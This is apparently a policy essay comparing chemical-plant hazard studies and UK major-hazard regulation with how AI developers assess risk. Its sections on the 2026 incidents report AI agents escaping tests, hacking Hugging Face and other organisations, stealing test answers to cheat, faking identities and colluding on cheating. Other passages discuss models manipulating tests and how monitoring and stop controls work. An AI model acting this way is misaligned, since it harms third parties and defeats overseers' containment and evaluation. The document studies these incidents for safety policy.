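"Hazard" has a narrower meaning in STPA than in the chemical engineers' glossary. It is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. Chlorine escaping from a tank would be a hazard in STPA, whereas the tank itself would be one under the glossary's definition.

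Suppose each update restarts the station's computer and sets off the low-chlorine alarm for a minute. After a few months the night operator silences the alarm from 2 to 4 a.m. One night the chlorine pump does not restart. The agent has installed the right update on the right station at the right time, so a HAZOP of the agent's task would find no deviation. An STPA team could find the problem by asking why the operator might not switch to manual control when the chlorine stops.

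Mylius argues that complex systems have properties that nobody can find by studying the components separately. AI products fit this description because they combine a model with filters, monitors, identity checks and incident procedures. STPA and HAZOP do differ, but the difference is easy to exaggerate. In the reactor example, the HAZOP team traced reverse flow from one vessel back into another, and a team that studied the chlorine line with an operator in the room might well hear about the silenced alarm. STPA makes that discussion more likely because its diagram includes the operator.

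Its question about timing also applies to another incident at OpenAI. On 20 September 2026, according to 日本時事新聞, an agent in training used a weakness in the network's address system to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but staff did not stop the job until two and a half hours after that. OpenAI has since built a central control that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. This is very useful if the order comes promptly, but it would not have shortened any time staff spent deciding whether to give one. The company also stops a job automatically when monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet, so staff don't have to make the decision in that case.

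Researchers have applied STPA to AI for several years. Mylius cites Rismani and colleagues (2024), who used case studies of narrow AI systems to trace how unsafe commands lead to losses, and Ayvali (2025), who applied the method to the wider process of developing AI. Ayvali's approach seems especially useful for a developer, whose commands include starting a training run, giving staff access to a model and approving a release. A general-purpose model in public use is harder to analyze, because its developer cannot diagram every system that customers will connect to it.

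The cost need not be very high. Mylius describes a pilot study at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of an ordinary online service. They found defects whose early discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". That estimate was made with hindsight, and the service was not a frontier model. But the effort was of roughly the same order as ICI's phenol study, and would cost little compared with training a frontier model. Mylius recommends that developers use STPA in addition to capability thresholds and tests.

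### Technical objections

Engineers can state a design intent for a pipe because somebody designed it to carry something. Training a large model adjusts billions of numbers until the model does well at its tasks, and no engineer gives any of them a purpose, so a HAZOP team has no design intent to examine line by line. Developers do write down how they want the whole model to behave, as Anthropic does in the public constitution it uses to shape its models. A team could apply guide words to a document like this, much as Lihou's conceptual HAZOP starts from the purpose of a chlorination unit before any drawings exist. If the intention is that a model keeps to the limits its user has set, the team can ask what happens when it keeps to none of them, or only some. This identifies deviations and consequences but not causes inside the model, because the team cannot trace a broken limit to a component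 as it would trace low flow to a dirty filter. The lack of design intent inside the model therefore rules out a line-by-line HAZOP of it, but is little obstacle to a study of the package service or the water utility, where people chose what each part is for.

Developers also learn much of what a model can do only after they have trained it. In its August report, Anthropic lists as one limitation of its case that relevant abilities might change suddenly with scale. The company also concedes in its policy that it cannot yet specify far in advance which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold. To cope with this, a developer could adapt ICI's sequence of six studies. It could study the training environment before training, its own systems before staff get access, and the public product before release, revising the earlier studies as it learned more. OpenAI's three stages already provide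 suitable points for these studies.

The first of those studies would have to assume abilities that the model may turn out not to have. A HAZOP team similarly works out consequences as though the protective systems did not exist. Before a training run, the team might assume that the model will find any route to the internet and then look for the routes. This assumption is workable for a model on an isolated computer, but a company that assumed a public product could do anything would never release it. At some point the company has to replace the assumption with test results, and the case for release can then be no better than the tests.

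Hostile users are a more serious problem. Unlike a faulty pump, an attacker can choose the worst moment and try a thousand different requests until one gets past the filters. HAZOP can include attackers as causes, as the OTHER THAN row does, which helps the team find where an attack could enter, but it cannot show that a filter will hold. Developers test that by having people and other models attack the safeguards, and even then Anthropic says it cannot give guarantees against attackers who keep adapting.

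The model may also be an unreliable source of evidence about itself. Anthropic expects that models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests, and wants very high standards of evidence once AI systems do much of the risk assessment. This complicates Mylius's hope that a systematic method would let language models do more of the analysis and spare human experts. Models could usefully suggest hazards, because people can judge each suggestion on its merits, but letting a model decide that a hazard does not matter would be much less safe. One of the many sections in Anthropic's August report is a review by Claude of the assessment of Claude models.

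The last objection is that nobody knows the failure rates. Engineers who use probabilistic risk assessment estimate the chance of each step towards an accident and combine them. For two steps, the chance of both is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

If a malicious file reaches the water utility's agent once in 10,000 updates, and the signature check misses one bad file in 100, a malicious update gets through about once in a million. But if the attacker has stolen the supplier's signing key, the check will miss every file the attacker signs, and the rate returns to once in 10,000. An AI developer will often have poor figures for both steps and know even less about how they depend on each other. Google DeepMind accepts that its assessments will often be partly subjective. The headings of Anthropic's claims use phrases such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely to be mitigated", which give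 no numbers to multiply.

A team can carry out a HAZOP without these figures. It can find that an agent is able to edit its own approved list, for example, without knowing how often the agent will try. The figures are needed to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. On Lihou's scale, an accident that kills several people should happen less often than once in 10,000 years. If the agent installs 100 updates a year, and any of them could cause such an accident, each update must have less than a one-in-a-million chance of causing one. To be 95% confident of this from testing alone, the utility would need to run about three million tests that closely resemble real use, without a single failure. It would be far more practical to give the chlorine pump a simple hardware limit that no software can change, and to test that instead.

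## What accidents did to the case for regulation

Before Flixborough, UK law did not require anything like a HAZOP. The accident began with a rushed repair, but the rules that followed covered the whole design and operation of a site.

### How the bypass failed

The Nypro works made a raw material for nylon. In one step, air bubbled through cyclohexane, a liquid much like petrol, in a row of six reactors. The cyclohexane was at 155 °C, far above its normal boiling point, and only pressure kept it liquid. The employment secretary appointed a Court of Inquiry 26 days after the explosion, and its report, *The Flixborough disaster* (Department of Employment, 1975), set out what went wrong.

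On the evening of 27 March 1974, staff found cyclohexane leaking from a crack in reactor 5. The next morning they saw that the crack was about six feet long. Managers met and decided to remove the reactor, connect reactors 4 and 6 with a pipe and restart as soon as possible. Only one person at the meeting was seriously worried about restarting before anyone knew why the reactor had cracked, or whether the other five had the same fault. The works engineer, a chartered mechanical engineer, had left early in the year and Nypro had not yet found a successor. The remaining staff treated the bypass as a routine plumbing job.

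The openings were 28 inches across, but the widest suitable pipe on the site was 20 inches. The two openings were at different heights, so the fitters welded three lengths of pipe into a dog-leg. They bolted it between two bellows, the flexible steel joints that let pipework expand as it heats up. Staff had checked that a 20-inch pipe could carry the flow and that a straight one could withstand the pressure, but nobody did calculations for the bent one. The only drawing was in chalk on the workshop floor. Nobody consulted the bellows manufacturer's guide, which warned against putting two bellows out of line without adequate support.

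The missing calculation is short. The pressure pushes on each end of the assembly with a force PA, where P is the pressure and A is the effective area of the bellows. Here PA was about 38 tonnes. In a straight pipe the two forces are in line and cancel out. In the dog-leg they acted along parallel lines a distance 2e apart, and so tended to turn the pipe. If the centres of the bellows are 2L apart, each bellows has to resist the turning with a sideways force of

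F = PAe/L.

The sideways force came to about 2.8 tonnes, and bellows are not meant to take any. Using the formula, the engineers would have seen that the design was wrong, although nobody at the time could have reliably predicted the pressure at which it would fail.

Scaffold poles supported the pipe from below, but nothing held it down or stopped it moving sideways. Staff tested it for leaks at 9 kg/cm², slightly above the working pressure of 8.8 but below the 11 at which the safety valves would open. The British Standard called for a test at more than 11. The Court thought such a test would almost certainly have broken the assembly and so averted the disaster.

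The plant was running again by 1 April, and the bypass gave no trouble for two months. Then another leak forced a shutdown. On Saturday 1 June, while staff were warming the plant up, the pressure and temperature in the bypass became more severe than at any time since the repair, though no higher than careful operators might allow. The bypass tore away and left two 28-inch holes. The escaping cyclohexane formed a vapour cloud, which exploded at about 4.53 p.m. with the force of 15 to 45 tons of TNT. Twenty-eight people died, including all 18 in the control room.

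The official counts of 36 injured on the site and 53 outside it leave out hundreds of people with minor injuries, which may be why accounts of the accident give different totals. The explosion also damaged 1,821 houses.

Experts have argued ever since about what set off the failure. Some told the Court that a nearby 8-inch pipe had ruptured first. The Court thought the chain of events this required was very unlikely, but HSE still allows that a fire on that pipe may have come first. IChemE describes a later theory, in which water mixed with the hot cyclohexane, vaporised and caused a sudden rise in pressure. The bypass fails in all these accounts, so the case for a hazard study depends little on which is correct.

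### Whether a hazard study would have prevented it

The Court judged that the plant's risk had been acceptable until Nypro modified it, and blamed the disaster wholly on a coincidence of unlikely errors in designing and installing the bypass. If that is right, a HAZOP of the original drawings would probably have changed little, because they showed six reactors and no bypass.

But the Court also found that nobody involved in designing or building the plant had envisaged an instantaneous major disaster, so they could hardly have judged the risk of one acceptable. A study of what would happen if most of the cyclohexane escaped at once might have led Nypro to move the control room, or to fit valves that closed automatically when the pressure dropped. The Court was cautious about this too, pointing out that people in a reinforced control room might have survived the explosion and then died in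 the fires.

The team would also have needed to know that a cloud of vapour can explode in the open air. About 40 of these explosions had occurred worldwide in 30 years, so a well-read engineer could have raised the possibility, but a typical design team of about 1970 might well not have included one. A method for estimating the damage had existed since 1968, but Turney notes that such methods were not in common use.

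Turney thinks that a HAZOP of every modification, including the bypass, together with the engineering standards the Court recommended, would almost certainly have prevented the disaster. The standards are important to that claim because a HAZOP alone might have missed the problem. A team that applied the guide word MORE to pressure would have asked how much the bypass could withstand, and nobody knew. But the same managers, with no mechanical engineer in the room, might have discussed only the flow and found it adequate.

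The procedure of a study might have helped even if the discussion was poor. One engineer at Nypro sketched proper supports for the bypass, but nobody fitted them and the engineer did not insist. A HAZOP worksheet would have recorded who was responsible for getting them fitted. A study also takes time. The Court believed that stopping to inspect the other reactors would have kept the plant shut for several days, and that the engineers would probably have noticed at least some of the problems with the bypass in that time.

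The Court's most direct recommendations fit the accident closely. For example, companies should design and test modifications to the same standards as the original plant, and a competent person should inspect a pressure system after any significant change. The later rules were much broader. Barrell's *Developments in the Control of Major Hazards*, written in December 1984, listed the duties that would soon apply to the most hazardous sites, including a written safety case, emergency plans and information for neighbours. About 250 sites with large stocks would have to comply, as would about 1,000 with smaller amounts of very dangerous materials.

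The expert committee broadened the case for regulation. The minister had asked the Court only for the causes and immediate lessons of the accident, but on the day he appointed it he also announced a committee to consider hazardous plants in general, from siting to maintenance. For that committee, the important fact about Flixborough was that a chemical plant could explode without warning and damage houses miles away, and the next explosion might have a cause other than a failed pipe.

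### What was ready before the explosion

Barrell, who worked in HSE's major hazards unit, traces official concern in the UK to the Chief Inspector of Factories' annual report for 1967. Plants had grown larger to save money, and many stood close to homes. In November 1968 a minister told Parliament that work had started on a major revision of safety law (Hansard, 1968). The Robens committee, which reviewed that law, suggested a specialist unit for major hazards in its 1972 report. That year the government also advised planning authorities to consult the factory inspectors before approving dangerous installations.

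A general safety bill was already before Parliament when the Flixborough plant exploded, so the explosion cannot have been the reason for drafting it. The bill became the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act two months later and gave ministers wide powers to make regulations, which they could then use for chemical plants.

Existing controls had barely constrained Nypro. The company stored about 434,000 gallons of cyclohexane and other flammable liquids, but its licences covered only 8,500 gallons, about 2%. The Court found that the unlicensed storage had no effect on the disaster, but called a licensing system that allowed it "clearly useless". When the junior employment minister, Harold Walker, presented the Court's report to the Commons on 12 May 1975, he said he was astonished to learn that no regulations covered pressurised processes like the one at Flixborough.

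Hansard (1975) shows that MPs were worried about other hazardous sites as well as repairs. Wyn Roberts said there were 184 sites with more than 100 tons of liquefied petroleum gas, and asked the government to ban new ones from urban areas. Tam Dalyell said that many members with chemical complexes in their constituencies felt "There but for the grace of God go we". Walker replied that the new Act allowed licensing and that the expert committee would consider the conditions for it. He refused to promise a published list of sites and their hazards.

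On 23 May, Sir Bernard Braine opened a debate on behalf of Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary. He said that 400 people had lived within a mile of the Nypro works, compared with 3,600 at Canvey. Walker's reply in Hansard (1975) helps explain why the next steps took years. Earlier laws had left some large storage sites without general inspection, so officials were still identifying the sites and did not know the full extent of the problem. Walker also did not want to rush the committee, because a wrong decision could misdirect resources. In both debates he quoted the Court's assurance that the risk of a similar disaster was already remote.

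Barrell credits Flixborough, more than any other event, with creating the political will for control. Most of the earlier accidents that caused concern had happened abroad. They led to warnings and advice, but it took the deaths at Flixborough to produce a national programme.

### Why some laws came faster

In the autumn of 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, without testing whether it was poisonous. Its solvent killed more than 100 people, many of them children. In 1988 an explosion and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. Both disasters led to laws that required companies to make a case for safety in advance.

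| Accident | What already existed | New duty | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir Sulfanilamide, 1937 | A food and drug bill, in Congress since 1933 | Show that a new drug is safe before selling it (1938) | Less than a year |
| Flixborough, 1974 | A general safety bill and ICI's hazard studies | Submit a safety report for the most hazardous sites (1984) | Ten years |
| Piper Alpha, 1988 | The safety report for chemical sites | Submit a safety case for each offshore installation (1992) | Four years |

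Congress had argued about its bill for years. The deaths broke the deadlock and led Congress to add the rule on new drugs, which closely matched the cause, since even a simple animal test would have revealed the poison. Lord Cullen's public inquiry into Piper Alpha did not report until November 1990, but it could recommend adapting a system that HSE already ran on land, whereas in 1974 there was no such system to copy. The number of deaths may also have affected how quickly regulation followed, but three cases are far too few to separate that effect from the effect of having a bill or system ready.

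Political scientists call such accidents focusing events. John Kingdon, who made the term popular in the 1980s, thought they rarely put a subject on the political agenda by themselves. Thomas Birkland tested the idea on earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in *After Disaster* (1997). He defined a focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that is harmful or a sign of greater harm to come, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at almost the same time. Attention in Congress often rose after these events, but what followed depended heavily on whether organised groups had proposals ready. A network of scientists and engineers pressed for action on earthquakes, but there was much less of one for hurricanes. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989, Congress passed an oil pollution law that had been stuck for more than a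 decade.

One objection is that people tend to recognise a focusing event only after the law has changed, in which case the theory explains very little. The table above has this fault because it includes only accidents that led to laws. DeLeo and colleagues, including Birkland, also pointed out in *During Disaster* (2021) that the concept was built around sudden events and fits a long crisis such as the COVID-19 pandemic less well. The research supports the modest conclusion that a disaster is more likely to change the law if somebody has already worked out what the law should say.

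### The AI incidents of 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. During a test of their hacking ability, they had taken test answers from Hugging Face's database to cheat. In the same incident, they also got into four accounts on other online services.

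Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. It reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found that its models had broken into three outside organisations (Chan, 2026, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*). That is about one incident for every 47,000 runs. Anthropic notified all three organisations on 27 July but had reached only two by the time it published its account.

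On 5 August, OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, both disclosed further cases of AI agents escaping tests. *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one agent had faked identities to plant malicious software and another had broken into a real website. The British evaluation involved agents running on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*.

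The known harm was intrusions, copied data and the work of investigating and repairing systems. None of the companies reported any injuries. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, saw no malicious intent by OpenAI and praised its help with the investigation, but added that no single company working in secret would solve AI safety.

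OpenAI shut down the research model involved and put stricter controls on its computers, accepting that this would slow its research. It also brought in outside advisers and asked the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research to assess how the models had behaved. Fortune (2026) reported that other AI executives were demanding details and that OpenAI's president had dodged journalists' questions.

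Governments mostly asked for information. The White House was monitoring the incident within two days of OpenAI's announcement (Revell, 2026, *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face*). In September, Republican senator Josh Hawley began an investigation of OpenAI (Solender and Curi, 2026, *Scoop*). Senators from both parties made separate demands (ABC News, 2026, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*). The European Commission also made inquiries. In Britain, the AI minister described the incidents, among others, to Parliament.

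### How close the comparison with Flixborough is

At both OpenAI and Nypro, the trouble came from an unusual arrangement that an analysis of the normal one would have missed. Nypro's staff had unknowingly weakened a sound plant with a bypass, while OpenAI had deliberately left off the safeguards it uses for customers so it could measure its models' full hacking ability. One model was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a law that required a hazard study only before release would not have covered it. Studying the bypass and the test environment might have changed both outcomes.

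The AI incidents are a stronger argument for general rules than the cause of the Flixborough explosion was. The Court could plausibly say that Nypro's combination of errors was unlikely to happen again, which isn't true of the AI incidents, since two companies and a government institute disclosed several within about three weeks. Fixing the particular flaws that the agents used is necessary, as better rules for modifying pipes were in 1975, but the repetition suggests a wider problem with how developers contain models during tests.

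AI incidents also leave better evidence than Flixborough did, at least for those with access to it. The explosion destroyed the control room's instruments and records, so the Court had to reconstruct the last shift without them. Anthropic could search its logs and find incidents it had not known about. But AI incidents are easier to miss than an explosion. The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026) reports that OpenAI's staff took weeks to notice that models in a test that spring were exchanging notes on how to cheat. The public might never have learned of some of these cases if the companies had not disclosed them.

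The investigations were also very different. The Court sat in public for 70 days and heard 173 witnesses, and Nypro had no say in who its members were. OpenAI ran its own review and chose the outsiders who took part. Those outsiders may have done excellent work, but a company that chooses its investigators can also limit what they see.

The greatest difference is that nobody died in the AI incidents. A chemical engineer might compare them to a large leak that drifts away without catching fire, which is a serious warning but seldom leads to a new law. MPs in 1975 spoke for constituents who had lost relatives or who lived beside similar plants. The victims in 2026 were mostly organisations, and the best known of them was on good terms with the company responsible. By Birkland's definition, the incidents are more a sign of greater harm to come than a disaster. Their political effect may prove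 closer to that of the foreign accidents of the 1960s than to that of Flixborough.

Deaths are not always needed to prompt regulation, however. California and the European Union had already passed laws on frontier AI before these incidents, and Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Researchers and policymakers worry about AI models breaking containment*, reported new calls for regulation the day after OpenAI's announcement. If a worse accident happens, the three older cases suggest that the speed of the response will depend partly on what has already been prepared. In 1974 Parliament had a bill and ICI had a method for hazard studies, but officials still had to find out where the dangerous sites were, and the duty to submit a safety report took ten years to introduce.

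## How UK law came to require a safety report

The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 does not mention safety reports. Ministers later required them through regulations, which did not need a second Act of Parliament.

### General duties and the power to add to them

Under the Act, an employer must protect its staff and run its business without endangering other people, such as families who live beside a refinery. Both duties apply "so far as is reasonably practicable", so an employer may leave out a precaution that would cost grossly more than it is worth. But if the case comes to court, the employer must prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

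These duties covered chemical plants, and a repair like Nypro's would probably have broken them. But an operator did not have to send the regulator any analysis of its hazards. Inspectors could order improvements or stop dangerous work, but they first had to know the site existed and then find the problem themselves.

The safety regulator usually drafted the later regulations, which added more specific duties, and the Act required it to consult before submitting them to ministers. Companies and trade unions could therefore comment on each draft.

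### The committee's plan and the hazard survey

The Advisory Committee on Major Hazards (ACMH), which included members from industry, published its first report in 1976. Williams labels its three proposals identification, prevention and mitigation. To identify the sites, the committee proposed that operators notify the authorities if they held more than a set quantity of any listed dangerous substance. Mitigation included keeping homes away from plants, making emergency plans, arranging for companies to help each other and telling the public what to do.

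Prevention depended on analysing what could go wrong, and the committee gave that job to the operator, which had the drawings and the people who ran the plant. HSE carried out one large analysis itself, at Canvey Island, whose hazards MPs had debated in 1975. HSE's *Safety Report Assessment Guide*, a manual for the officials who examine safety reports, summarises the results. The first study, published in 1978, found unacceptable risks to the public. The companies accepted that they had to reduce them, even though nobody had agreed what level of risk was acceptable. A second study in 1981 put the risks about 20 times lower, but part of the drop came from better methods of calculation and from counting measures that were still only proposals. HSE could hardly have done the same for the whole country, where Barrell counted about 1,750 notified sites by the end of 1984.

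In 1978 the Health and Safety Commission, which then supervised HSE, published draft Hazardous Installations (Notification and Survey) Regulations. The draft had three levels: notification, a hazard survey and a detailed assessment. In *Assessment of Chemical Plant for the Proposed Hazardous Installations (Notification and Survey) Regulations*, Barrell told chemical engineers what sort of questions a survey should answer. These included whether the company had identified every cause of a runaway reaction, whether the instruments would detect the start of a fault, how much of the plant's safety depended on its operators' efficiency, and whether the company had an adequate system for controlling modifications, which Nypro had lacked at Flixborough.

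The survey also had to cover the effects of a release outside the site. The company would estimate how much material could escape, how it would behave in the air and whether people nearby could get away. Barrell noted that evacuation may be of little use against a fireball, which happens too quickly, but that an evacuation planned in advance might save people from a drifting toxic cloud.

Companies sometimes shared a hazard, for example when their tanks were on the same pipeline. Under the scheme Barrell described, each firm would survey its own installation if valves could reliably cut it off from the rest. Otherwise, the firms would have to survey their installations together. A similar rule could determine when an AI developer and its customer have to study a system together.

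### Why the survey rules never became law

The draft's title named both notification and a survey, but the regulations that followed four years later, in 1982, required only notification. Operators had to tell HSE where their sites were and give some details of what they did there, and HSE passed the information to local authorities and the emergency services. HSE still knew little about how well operators were controlling the hazards.

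HSE planned to deal with that in a second set of regulations, which would have required any operator holding at least ten times the notification quantity of a listed substance to survey its hazards and precautions in detail and send HSE the results. Before HSE could introduce them, the European Commission signalled that it would propose a directive, a law that each member state has to put into its own legislation. Several accidents had prompted the proposal, including two in consecutive years. In 1975 propylene escaped and exploded at Beek in the Netherlands, killing 14 people. In 1976 a runaway reaction at a pesticide plant in Seveso, Italy, contaminated almost 2,000 hectares with dioxin and other toxic substances, and more than 70,000 animals died. The directive became popularly known as the Seveso Directive.

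British negotiators tried to make the directive as similar as possible to what the UK already planned. If the UK had gone ahead with its own rules, it would still have had to implement the directive, and operators might have finished a British survey and then had to start on a European report with different contents.

They largely succeeded. Barrell credits the ACMH's reports with helping to form the basis of the European approach, and the safety report in the 1982 directive did much the same job as the hazard survey. Both Barrell and Williams worked for HSE, so they had some reason to stress its influence. But Williams also reports that British officials thought the directive was badly and confusingly worded, with lists that were too complicated and some quantities set at the wrong level. They pressed for a complete review for years. The Commission agreed that one was necessary but did little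 about it until 1989, when the Council of Ministers took up a French proposal to add land-use planning.

Europe was responsible for only part of the delay. The survey rules had been in draft since 1978, four years before the directive appeared in 1982. The UK then put the directive into law within about two years, through the Control of Industrial Major Accident Hazards Regulations 1984 (CIMAH), half the time it had taken to get from the 1978 draft to a simple duty to notify.

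CIMAH set two levels of duty to demonstrate safety. The operator of any site under the regulations had to be able to show in general terms that it had identified and controlled its major hazards. Operators of the most hazardous sites also had to put this demonstration in writing and send it to HSE. Because they had to describe the possible accidents and the precautions against them before an inspector asked, HSE no longer had to discover a weakness before it could ask about it.

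### What industry and HSE argued about

According to Williams, the safety report caused more concern and difficulty at first than any other part of CIMAH. Industry and HSE discussed how much detail a report needed, how far operators had to calculate the consequences of an accident, and whether they had to estimate probabilities. They also discussed whether operators would have to fit new safety devices to old plants when a report revealed a risk.

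The last question was potentially the most expensive. A company with a twenty-year-old plant might worry that an honest report would commit it to rebuilding half the site, which would give it a reason to be less candid. In principle the report did not add to the company's obligations, because the 1974 Act already required it to take any reasonably practicable precaution. But it is much harder to put off a repair once the regulator has read the company's account of why it is needed.

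Industry avoided the most demanding requirement on probabilities. HSE reminds its assessors that the later regulations do not require a full quantified risk assessment, in which the operator calculates the frequency and extent of each kind of harm. HSE expects more figures from sites where an accident could kill more people, but a well-argued qualitative report can be enough for less dangerous sites.

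HSE also worried about the cost of reading the reports. Barrell asked in December 1984 whether anyone could justify spending scarce resources on safety cases for the 1,000 or so sites with smaller stocks of very dangerous materials. HSE's Major Hazards Assessment Unit had existed only since 1979. To supplement its own staff, it was paying the safety directorate of the UK Atomic Energy Authority about £730,000 a year for the equivalent of 17 people's work.

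Industry also helped build the technical basis for the reports. HSE had received several hazard surveys before the law required them, but many relied on assumptions without giving data or references, so checking them took HSE a disproportionate amount of work. Barrell therefore suggested that HSE and industry agree early which assumptions were acceptable, for example about how fast a liquid leaks from a hole or how a heavy gas spreads. HSE and industry also worked together on research, including large trials at Maplin Sands and Thorney Island. This arrangement was risky because companies were helping to set the standards by which HSE would judge them, but without it HSE would have had to settle the same scientific questions again for every site.

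The consultation continued when Europe rewrote the directive in the 1990s. HSE chaired a committee that included the Confederation of British Industry, the Trades Union Congress, local authorities and emergency planners. The UK did not get everything it asked for. It wanted the new directive to cover pipelines, for instance, but too few other countries agreed.

### From sending a report to waiting for an answer

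The timing rules changed when the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations (COMAH) replaced CIMAH in 1999.

| Regulations | New sites | Sites already operating |
|---|---|---|
| CIMAH 1984 | Send the report at least three months before operating | Send it by 1989 |
| COMAH 1999 | Send a report before construction and another before operation, and wait for the regulator's conclusions each time | Send it by 3 February 2001 at the latest, or by 3 February 2002 if the site had never sent a CIMAH report |
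| COMAH 2015 | As in 1999 | Send it by 1 June 2016 at the latest |

In December 1984 Barrell gave the 1989 date as 1 January, but that was the timetable "at the time of writing", when the regulations had not quite become law, and it may have changed.

Under CIMAH, a company that planned to open a plant on 1 June had to send HSE its safety report by 1 March. HSE had no deadline for replying, so the company could start even if HSE had not replied or read the report. HSE could still use its general powers to stop a dangerous plant, but it had to act within those three months to prevent start-up.

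Under *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 1999*, a company could no longer start just because the regulator had not replied. It had to wait for the regulator's conclusions. The regulator is the "competent authority", which at most sites means HSE working with an environment agency. The 2015 regulations keep the rule and extend it to changes in the amount of dangerous material on a site. The authority has to reply within "a reasonable period of time", but the regulations set no number of days, so a company can no longer tell from them exactly when it will be free to open.

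The 1999 regulations also added the stop before construction, for which the operator must send a first safety report. By the time a plant is ready to operate, its owner has spent most of the money, and moving the control room would be very expensive. The earlier report lets the regulator object to the control room's position while the plant is still being designed. Because the operator cannot know everything at this stage, the regulations ask only for information that it could reasonably be expected to have. The operator can send the first report in several parts, and the second report does not have to repeat anything that is still correct.

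These two stops come close to studies 3 and 5 in ICI's sequence, so a company already following that sequence would have had much of the evidence ready for each stop.

Sites that were already operating sent their reports by the deadline and kept running while HSE read them. This was probably unavoidable, since closing hundreds of working plants until HSE had finished would have been very costly. But it meant that the strictest part of the law applied only to new plants, not to the old ones that had worried MPs in 1975.

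### Why this is not a licence

Under regulation 9 of *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015* (*Requirements relating to the preparation of safety reports*), the operator must wait for "the conclusions of the competent authority's examination" before starting, but those conclusions need not be favourable. Regulation 22 requires the authority either to send its conclusions or, if necessary, to prohibit the site from operating. An operator that receives criticisms but no prohibition may therefore legally start without the regulator's approval. It still has its other duties, and it would be foolish to ignore the criticisms.

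A licence applicant has to persuade the authority, which can refuse if it remains doubtful. Under COMAH, the authority needs grounds to prohibit operation. It must do so when the operator's measures for preventing or limiting major accidents are seriously deficient, and it may do so when the operator has failed to send information the regulations require. If the assessors find a report thin but cannot point to anything seriously wrong with the plant, they can ask for more information and delay their conclusions until it arrives, which in practice may work much like a refusal. Once they have sent their conclusions, they have to make the case for stopping the plant.

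One argument for this arrangement is that responsibility stays with the operator, who cannot say after an explosion that HSE approved the plant. The argument against it is that the public may reasonably assume a plant has official approval if its owner had to wait for an official response. The UK chose a stricter rule for offshore oil and gas installations, which have needed a safety case accepted by HSE since the regulations that followed Piper Alpha.

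An operator has to report how it will control dangerous materials and then wait, but it needs permission to keep large quantities of them at a new site. This permission is called hazardous substances consent and is required under planning law. The planning authority decides whether the location is suitable, with advice from HSE. In 1984, when the consent was still a proposal, Barrell wrote that it would complement CIMAH.

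### How HAZOP entered the law without a rule

None of these regulations tells an operator to hold a HAZOP. HSE had avoided choosing a method from the beginning. In the paper on the 1978 draft, Barrell compared four approaches that companies had used in their early surveys:

- Informal discussion among managers needed few staff, but it was likely to miss important hazards and suited only simple plants.
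- Checklists might not fit the plant in question, and people who knew them too well could stop paying attention.
- Guide words were useful and worked particularly well for a team from several disciplines.
- Fault trees, which work backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it, were generally reliable but slow and expensive. Some plants were hazardous and complicated enough to justify them.

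Barrell added that a team often used guide words first and then drew fault trees for the hazards it had found. HSE did not insist on any of the four. It asked for an adequate survey each time, and accepted that this could range from a qualitative account to a fully numerical one.

The present regulations, *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015*, take the same approach. Two of their schedules set requirements for hazard analysis without naming a method. *Requirements and matters to be addressed by safety management systems* requires operators to adopt procedures for "systematically identifying major hazards" in normal and abnormal operation, including work by subcontractors, and to assess how likely and how severe they are. The next schedule lists the minimum contents of a safety report. The operator must describe the possible major accidents in detail, with their probability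 or the conditions in which they might happen, and summarise the events that could trigger them. These must include operational causes, external causes such as an accident at a neighbouring site, and natural causes such as floods.

A HAZOP produces much of this material, but the report must also contain, for example, maps or descriptions of the areas an accident could affect and a review of past accidents with the same substances and processes.

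One criterion in HSE's guide for assessors, written for the 1999 regulations and for sites with highly flammable liquids, is that the operator has used a systematic process to identify all foreseeable major accidents. HSE gives as examples HAZOP, event trees (which trace what might follow a failure) and failure modes and effects analysis (which covers the ways each component could fail). HSE states that the regulations do not specifically require any of them. An operator may instead describe the plant in detail and go through the hazards of each part in turn.

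An operator that takes this second route has more to prove, because it should provide evidence that it has not overlooked any sequence of events. A tank might overfill in half a dozen ways, for example, and the report has to deal with each one. A report that misses some does not comply, although HSE expects less depth where the hazards are smaller. HSE also ranks the methods by the scale of hazard they suit, with checklists at the bottom and HAZOP higher up. A large refinery could try to satisfy an assessor without a HAZOP or something similar, but it would have to do most of the same work and then explain why it had not used the recognised method.

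Because the law doesn't prescribe a method, a company can adopt a better one without waiting for ministers to amend the regulations. But the assessors then have to judge whether an unfamiliar method is good enough. An AI developer under a similar rule could choose STPA, HAZOP or its own method. It could also submit only a list of threat models, but it would then have to show how it knew the list was complete.

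### The United States and New South Wales

American law is more specific about the method. Since 1992 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's rule on process safety management has required employers with large amounts of highly hazardous chemicals to analyse each process using at least one of six methods or "an appropriate equivalent methodology". The six are what-if questions, a checklist, a combination of the two, HAZOP, failure modes and effects analysis, and fault trees. An employer can therefore comply without a HAZOP, and may use a checklist instead if it is appropriate to the process.

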